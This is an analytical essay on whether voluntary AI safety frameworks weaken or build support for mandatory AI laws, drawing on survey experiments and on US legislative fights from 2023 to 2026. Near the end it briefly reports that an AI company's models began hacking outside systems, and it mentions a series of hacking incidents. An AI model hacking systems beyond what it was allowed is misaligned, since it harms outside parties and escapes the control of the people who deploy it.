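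| Voluntary program | Support for strict rules | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | |
| All firms, deep action | 49 | −20 |
| All firms, shallow action | 55 | −14 |
| Half the firms, deep action | 66 | −3 |
| Half the firms, shallow action | 67 | −2 |

The share of firms taking part mattered far more than how much each firm did. Going from half the firms to all of them added 17 points to the effect of a deep program and 12 points to that of a shallow one. Going from shallow to deep action added only 6 points when every firm took part, and 1 point when half did. The activists may have reasoned that a partial program leaves the worst firms untouched, so a law is still needed to deal with them.

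An industry that wanted only to avoid regulation would therefore try to sign up every firm and ask little of each. The shallow program had 70 percent of the deep program's effect, presumably at a much lower cost. This strategy is worse for the public than the bargain in Maxwell and colleagues' model, where firms have to offer enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the cost.

Fairly modest programs made voters and officials, like the activists, less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effects were generally strongest when the whole industry joined. The result for officials is important because they are closer to the decision than voters are and probably better informed, which suggests that forestalling does not depend on fooling people who pay little attention.

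Voluntary action reduced the activists' support for strict rules, but their support was still 49 points even when every firm joined the deepest program.

A Swiss study reached a similar conclusion about rules for companies that operate in other countries. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) used a national referendum, which brings it closer to a real political decision than most survey experiments.

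### When corporate action raises support

Announcing a change in corporate practice can also increase support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's politics. Dana and Nadler (2019) found this in two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which examined politically contested practices such as selling cage-free eggs and managing forests sustainably. They considered that people might think companies had the problem under control and see no need for a law, or that a company's decision might make them notice a problem that needed one.

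The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already chosen to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programs.

If several large supermarkets stop selling eggs from caged hens, a shopper who had never thought about hens learns that some people consider cages a problem and that large companies can afford to do without them. A law that holds every other shop to the supermarkets' standard then looks reasonable. But if food companies cut their plastic packaging by a fifth, a total ban would still require much more of them, and the remaining problem looks smaller, so the voluntary cut acts as a substitute for the ban.

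AI companies' frameworks could raise support for some mandatory rules and lower it for others. SB 53's framework requirement made an existing practice compulsory. A law that let a government agency block the release of a dangerous model would go much further. Knowing that companies already have frameworks might make people more likely to support the first law and less likely to support the second. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it fits both sets of environmental results. If it is correct, Karnofsky and the critics of frameworks are each right about a different kind of law.

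Differences between the participants may also explain some of the difference in results. Audubon's affiliates presumably knew about environmental problems already, so a voluntary program could reassure them but would teach them little, whereas members of the public who first hear about an issue from a company have more to learn. The effects in Dana and Nadler's studies also vary with political orientation, so a population average could hide groups that respond quite differently.

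### How strongly do people prefer government rules for AI?

When asked directly about AI, Americans prefer mandatory rules by wide margins. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

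In August 2025 the University of Maryland (2025) reported on a survey in which respondents heard arguments for and against regulating AI. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both Republicans and Democrats ended up supporting five proposals for AI rules that were then before Congress.

An experiment in seven countries suggests that the preference for government over technology firms is broad but not very strong. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 using a conjoint design, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every respondent judged nine pairs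 of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Random assignment lets the researchers isolate the effect of each feature. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal.

| Country | Respondents | Aims at safety, not innovation | Made by firms, not government |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,036 | +1.3 | −10.5 |
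| Germany | 2,010 | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | +22.2 | −5.2 |
| United States | 2,012 | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| India | 2,060 | +3.0 | −1.6 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | +9.3 | +2.6 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | +14.2 | +3.0 |
| All seven | 14,239 | +12.5 | −2.9 |

The effects of firm-made rules in India and South Africa could be due to chance, as could the small safety effects in China and India. Overall, a rule's aim mattered about four times as much as who made it. The two proposals in a pair had the same kind of rule-maker about 43 percent of the time. When they differed, people therefore chose the government-made rule about 52.5 percent of the time. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time.

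Even the small preference for government may be partly an effect of the survey itself. It was 4 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. The average was 2.9 points, so the preference must have been close to zero when respondents first encountered the choice. Some people may have had no view until they had thought about several examples.

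The American results look very different from the AI Policy Institute's 38-point lead for government-led standards. This is partly because the institute asked which option people prefer, while the experiment measured how much that preference matters relative to other things they want. A person can prefer government rules when asked only about that, yet choose a rule written by firms because it puts safety first.

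A voluntary commitment that seems to make AI safe could satisfy many voters if they care more about safety than about who provides it. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this, because they asked people who should make the rules without telling them what any company had already done. They asked about the workplace, policing and warfare, but not about catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the answers varied by subject. Firm-made rules lost 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but only 0.6 in the workplace, which could be chance.

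The preference for government was 8.6 points stronger among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Officials and leading activists belong to this group more often than the public does, so they may be harder to satisfy with self-regulation. If so, forestalling may be weaker among them, although the officials in Malhotra and colleagues' study still responded to voluntary programs.

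### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim by Gebru, Bender and other critics that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Across three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

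Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about catastrophe makes people worry less about other harms.

The experiment is weaker evidence about politics. If a committee has time for only one AI bill, a bill on biological weapons could displace one on discrimination even if voters care about both. The participants also read headlines, and they might have been more suspicious of statements by companies with products to sell.

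Greater worry about AI also doesn't necessarily mean greater demand for a law. In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI mostly as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than those who saw it mostly as an opportunity, and they preferred safety to innovation more strongly. But how people saw AI made less difference to whether they wanted government or firms to write the rules. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore increase demand for safety more than demand for government control, which would allow a company to offer its own framework as the answer.

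### Would trust in AI companies make a difference?

A commitment should reassure people less if they do not believe it, and many Americans distrust AI companies. In a 2024 David Binder Research poll on California's SB 1047, 66 percent of likely voters did not trust companies developing AI to give enough attention to safety, while 25 percent did.

Many people are also suspicious when companies ask for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June about rules AI companies had proposed. About 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the most common view is thus close to Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. Verasight's *What do Americans from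 both parties agree on?* found that, during a dispute between the government and Anthropic over a new model, twice as many people trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic.

Voluntary commitments could still lower support for AI laws. Audubon's affiliates were probably not inclined to trust polluters, yet a universal program reduced their support for strict rules by up to 20 points. The trust people express in general may not predict how they respond to a specific action. Survey results also differ on how trust relates to support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 1,099 Americans, those who trusted the government were more supportive of both mild and strong AI rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms.

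More importantly, participants in an experiment usually take what they read as fact, so they believe that an environmental program described as cutting pollution does cut it. With AI frameworks, newspaper readers may learn that a company published a commitment, and later that the company changed it. An experiment that mentioned only the commitment would probably overstate how much such promises reassure people.

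One small experiment suggests that bad news about safeguards could have a larger effect than good news. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a study in which 768 members of the public were asked to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own. One group was told that the company had safeguards against suffering in the model, another that it had none, and a third was told nothing about safeguards. About 42 percent of the third group supported the project, compared with 48 percent of those told there were safeguards and 21 percent of those told there were none.

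Many people may assume that a company has taken precautions, so they learn little from an announcement and are shocked when precautions are absent. The study was about AI welfare and support for a project, so it is only a loose guide to support for laws against catastrophic risk. But if the pattern holds there too, a company's framework might weaken demand for a law less than a broken promise would strengthen it.

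### Unfamiliar harms and a small industry

People can roughly picture how much plastic remains after a voluntary cut, but they have much more trouble judging whether a company's protection against biological weapons is adequate, since even specialists disagree about where the thresholds should be. If they cannot tell a deep commitment from a shallow one, they may respond to both in the same way. The activists gave firms only a little more credit for deep action on environmental problems than for shallow action, and the difference could be even smaller with AI.

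Unfamiliarity could also have the opposite effect. A framework that explains how a model might help a novice make a weapon may be where a reader first learns of the danger, and, like the announcement about eggs, it could persuade them that there is something to regulate. The effect would depend on whether they remember the danger or the promise to deal with it.

Forestalling is more likely in AI because the industry is small. An environmental program may need dozens or hundreds of firms to cooperate before it covers a whole industry, but only a handful of companies train the most capable American models. They have often acted together, as at Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026, when nearly all the leading American developers signed voluntary commitments. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest drop in support under these conditions.

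It is less certain whether people would see such a group as the whole industry. Someone who worries about Chinese developers may see a pledge by every American company as a pledge by half the firms. Malhotra and colleagues' results for activists compare half the firms with all of them, so they do not show whether activists would treat 90 percent as nearly everyone or whether one prominent holdout would undo the effect.

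A direct experiment on AI would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell four groups that either all or only half of the leading developers have safety frameworks, and that those frameworks are either demanding or weak. A fifth group, the control, would be told nothing. Researchers could then ask everyone whether they support a law that makes frameworks compulsory, and whether they support a stricter one that lets the government block releases. With 200 people in each group, the survey would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support from 50 to 36 percent. Having the same chance of detecting a 3-point drop would take more than 4,000 people per group. Another version could add that a company has since weakened its promise.

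### What people tell pollsters and what becomes law

Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting a law, and their support depends on the alternatives the question offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 percent of voters wanted to ban a local data center when asked about one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the institute added the option of a data center with mandatory safeguards. People who seem committed to a strict measure will often accept a milder one if it is offered. The milder option here was still mandatory, so the result does not show that they would accept a company's promise.

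Most polls on AI laws do not mention that companies already have safety frameworks. They may therefore overstate the support a law would keep once its opponents pointed to these voluntary commitments. Polls could also understate support, if people know so little about AI that a serious accident would quickly change their minds.

Who pays for a poll also matters. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 percent of Massachusetts voters in July 2026 supported a bill that would require large developers to have safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Anthropic, which the bill would presumably cover, sponsored the poll.

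Large public majorities do not guarantee that a bill becomes law. David Binder Research found that 77 percent of California's likely voters supported SB 1047, and that support rose to 82 percent once they had heard its main provisions, but Newsom vetoed it. Voters rarely choose a governor because of one technical bill, while companies and advocacy groups follow every amendment. A 20-point fall in enthusiasm among activists could change the outcome more than the same fall among voters, because activists call legislators, raise money and keep pressing for a bill.

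## How voluntary commitments have figured in legislative fights

Holden Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that company practice would become a "floor" for regulation. By February 2026 he could point to some success, because much of the most promising AI regulation that had passed or nearly passed was a requirement to have a safety framework. But no legislature had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions. He had hoped the frameworks would help build a consensus for rules strict enough to keep the risk low, and he found disappointingly little interest in such rules.

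Opponents of regulation can use the same commitments to argue that a law is unnecessary, or that it can wait.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

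The Biden administration presented these promises as a first step. It said it was also drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The Center for AI Safety, which would lead the statement against Anthropic three years later, strongly supported the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would "set the stage" for binding measures.

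The executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the government, so a practice that companies had promised in July became partly compulsory within four months. But a president can cancel an executive order at will, and Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its computing threshold survived in California, where both major state bills on frontier AI used it.

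Congress never turned the commitments into a statute. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a license from an independent body, but no such law passed. A year after the first commitments, *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate* quoted Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, who thought that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies keep their promises. She treated the promises as a poor substitute for a law. Congress had not passed a general AI law before July 2023 either, so its later inaction is weak evidence that the commitments prevented one.

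### SB 1047 and its veto

In California, supporters of SB 1047 used AI companies' own promises against them. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

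While the bill was before the legislature, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, Wiener replied that it only asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to doing. This is the simplest form of Karnofsky's "floor" argument. It is awkward for a company because objecting to the law can sound like admitting that it might not keep its word.

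A company can answer that a promise it interprets itself is very different from a duty interpreted by a court. OpenAI might have fully intended to test every model and still not have wanted an attorney general to decide whether the tests were good enough. But its stated objections were that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI.

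Anthropic made a more careful version of Wiener's argument. After lawmakers adopted some of the changes it had requested, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He pointed out that the required protocols resembled the frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had, which suggested that the requirement was workable. The argument for making it compulsory was that other companies had no framework or had been vague, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework.

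Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He also warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", a criticism often made of voluntary frameworks. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

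The veto is poor evidence that voluntary commitments forestalled legislation. The commitments may have helped lobbyists in private, but the reasons Newsom gave publicly were about the bill's design. He was also under pressure from much of the technology industry and from prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

### How SB 53 passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept some parts of the earlier bill and left out others.

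| Provision of SB 1047 | Common practice among leading developers by 2025? | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety protocol that the developer must follow | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | No | Yes, with a longer deadline |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Partly: several had promised to hold such a model back, but judged the risk themselves | No |

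Karnofsky thinks that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. The first row and the rows on audits and shutdown fit his view. But the legislature kept incident reports and whistleblower protection, although few companies had adopted them, and dropped the ban on risky releases, although several companies had promised something like it. A simpler explanation is that the legislature kept the provisions that burdened developers least. Voluntary practice may still have mattered, since legislators can learn from it how much a safeguard burdens developers.

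Companies again cited voluntary action on both sides of the debate. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that the bill would formalize what leading developers already did. It warned that without a law, competition could push them to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a voluntary federal agreement could have replaced a legal duty under California law. SB 53 includes only a much narrower provision, which allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

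SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary commitments have influenced a law, because the legislature cited the companies' frameworks in its findings and then made frameworks compulsory. It is less clear whether California would have passed a law without them. Newsom's expert group had recommended disclosure combined with outside checks, which gave him a kind of bill he could sign. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. If the moratorium had become law, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53, regardless of how many companies had frameworks.

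Once one state has passed a law, others can copy it without looking at what companies do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. A legislature can also require a safeguard before the industry has adopted it. Illinois went beyond common practice by requiring annual audits, and its governor signed the law in July 2026, almost three months before the leading developers jointly promised to hire auditors.

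### The "voluntary framework" of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

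The companies agreed to the details of the framework at the White House in early August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present. Smaller developers were unhappy that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers two months later, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

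This case does not fit the economists' account of forestalling. A company that had just seen a competitor lose its best models for 19 days had a strong reason to volunteer, whether or not Congress was likely to act. Without a vote, the government obtained part of what a licensing law would have given it. But a licensing law would normally specify which models it covers and how developers can appeal, and outsiders could check whether officials applied the same standard to everyone.

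Government testing of models could weaken or strengthen support for legislation. A senator who wants the government to test models might be satisfied that it now does. Another might conclude that officials already have this power in practice and that only a statute can limit it.

### The accord of September 2026

By mid-September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call to slow down, the companies were pressing for federal rules more urgently than the government was. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards,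 according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee looked more promising. Among the companies, OpenAI supported them most strongly, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, thought the talks might advance that week.

On 29 September, Trump met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI at the White House, and the companies signed a one-page agreement. News reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The agreement has four parts: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to apply them, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee that reviews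 progress. It includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Politicians immediately used the agreement in debates over legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and did not commit Congress to any bill. When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

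The signatories were more cautious. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called the agreement a start, and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Republican senator Thom Tillis also saw it as the beginning of a process. He suggested that the industry could work out which rules it could operate under, and perhaps some form of certification, while state legislatures took guidance from what Washington was doing.

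On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. Another supporter, Andy Kim, cited the recent accidents and the steps some companies had taken to address the risks.

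Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to the request for unanimous consent. One objection is enough to block such a request, so the defeat does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Cruz thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges", and insisted that a federal law must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He did not cite the companies' agreement. He added that he was working on a different bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

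The agreement had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have kept its promise.

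### The bills still before Congress

The agreement did not stop lawmakers from proposing stricter rules. In early December, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status |
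|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | Board with enforceable standards; access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it in September |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Cruz wants it to address state laws and give independent judges a role | Still in preparation in late September |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not passed |
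| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models do to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

These proposals show that legislators can draft bills that go well beyond the practices companies have already adopted, although passing a bill is much harder than drafting one.

The proposals also differ on federal preemption, the power of a national law to override state laws. None of the three that Transformer described would override a stronger state law. OpenAI made a very different proposal in June, the day after Trump's executive order. It would write the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".

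Preemption could turn Karnofsky's floor into a ceiling. Suppose companies adopt frameworks, California makes them compulsory, and Congress then passes a similar requirement. Voluntary practice would have led to a national law, as its defenders hoped, but if that law preempted stricter state rules, no state could later require more, such as approval before release. The public would gain if most states would otherwise have done nothing, and could lose if several were about to go further.

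### The case for self-regulation

Self-regulation can be much faster than legislation. The companies signed their agreement in September 2026 and promised to have auditors by the end of December. Illinois's audit requirement, which became law in July, does not apply until January 2028, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. When the best models change every few months, a rule that arrives two years late may cover technology nobody uses any more. Johnson similarly said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

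Companies understand their models better than officials do. Trump argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for an outsider to examine. A company can also replace an outdated test within weeks, without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

Six companies agreed to outside auditors while Congress was deadlocked. One of them was Meta, whose own policy proposals had not mentioned audits. If the realistic alternative to the agreement was no federal rule at all, the public is better off with it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions unanswered.

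The main reply is that somebody has to act when a company breaks its promise. On the day of the agreement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better expertise did not help, because the people who had it did not make the decision. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

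Speed, expertise and flexibility are good reasons to let companies design their own safeguards, but not to leave broken promises unpunished. Congress could treat the September agreement the way SB 53 treats frameworks, by letting each company choose its auditor's methods but setting a deadline for the report and a fine for missing it. Companies might respond by promising less, so the law would also need a minimum standard for the audit.

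### Did the commitments make the difference?

The order of events suggests that the September agreement did not cause the deadlock in Congress. The press was reporting a deadlock two weeks before the companies signed, Trump already opposed regulation, and the Senate Commerce talks had not yet produced a bill. Johnson's praise shows that the agreement gave him a reason to offer for inaction. Showing that it changed his mind would require evidence that he had previously been willing to bring a bill to a vote.

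The agreement could still have prolonged the deadlock. In mid-September, House Democrats could say nothing was being done about dangerous models, but by October a reluctant Republican could point to six signatures and an audit plan. This would matter most for the few undecided lawmakers. The bills from Schiff and Trahan are little evidence of how those lawmakers reacted, since both sponsors are Democrats who already wanted stronger rules. The bill from Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar would be a better test. If its sponsors drop it or remove its audit requirements because companies are already hiring auditors, that would be good evidence that the agreement forestalled mandatory rules.

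The effect of a commitment probably also depends on the government that asks for it. In 2023 the White House obtained promises while planning further rules, and within months it imposed a reporting duty by executive order. In 2026 it obtained similar promises while opposing legislation, and no statute had followed by December. But the two cases differ in many other ways. Biden might have issued his order without the July commitments, and Congress passed no law on frontier AI under either president.

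California allows a better comparison because SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor a year apart. Several leading developers had frameworks before the first bill failed, so frameworks alone cannot explain why the second became law. The bill's content and the advice Newsom received changed more. The frameworks most likely provided a requirement that was still acceptable after the more demanding ones were dropped. That supports Karnofsky's later, narrower view that law follows measures that do not slow companies down. Critics who worry that legislators settled for the easy requirement because it was available may also be right.

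Drafts and private letters could help settle whether voluntary commitments weaken mandatory rules or support them. If a company told a legislator that its framework made an audit clause unnecessary, and the clause disappeared from the next draft, the case that the commitment caused the removal would be much stronger. If a legislator kept a clause after a company showed that it already met it at little cost, that would support the opposite view. A change in a lawmaker's position soon after a promise would also be informative, if no major accident or election happened at the same time.

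If voluntary commitments reduce demand for a law, demand should rise when a company abandons one. Karnofsky expected that regulators could interpret Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause in two ways. They might conclude that the company's safety recommendations were not serious and not worth putting into law, or that companies could not keep the risk low without regulation. Stronger bills appeared in the following months, but a series of hacking incidents in the same period probably influenced legislators far more than one company's policy change.

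Audits may provide a clearer case in 2027. California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 at a time when few developers hired independent auditors, and six of the largest have now promised to hire them. If Wiener or another legislator proposes the requirement again, companies will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. They may argue instead that the promises make a law unnecessary, and the outcome will show whether legislators agree.
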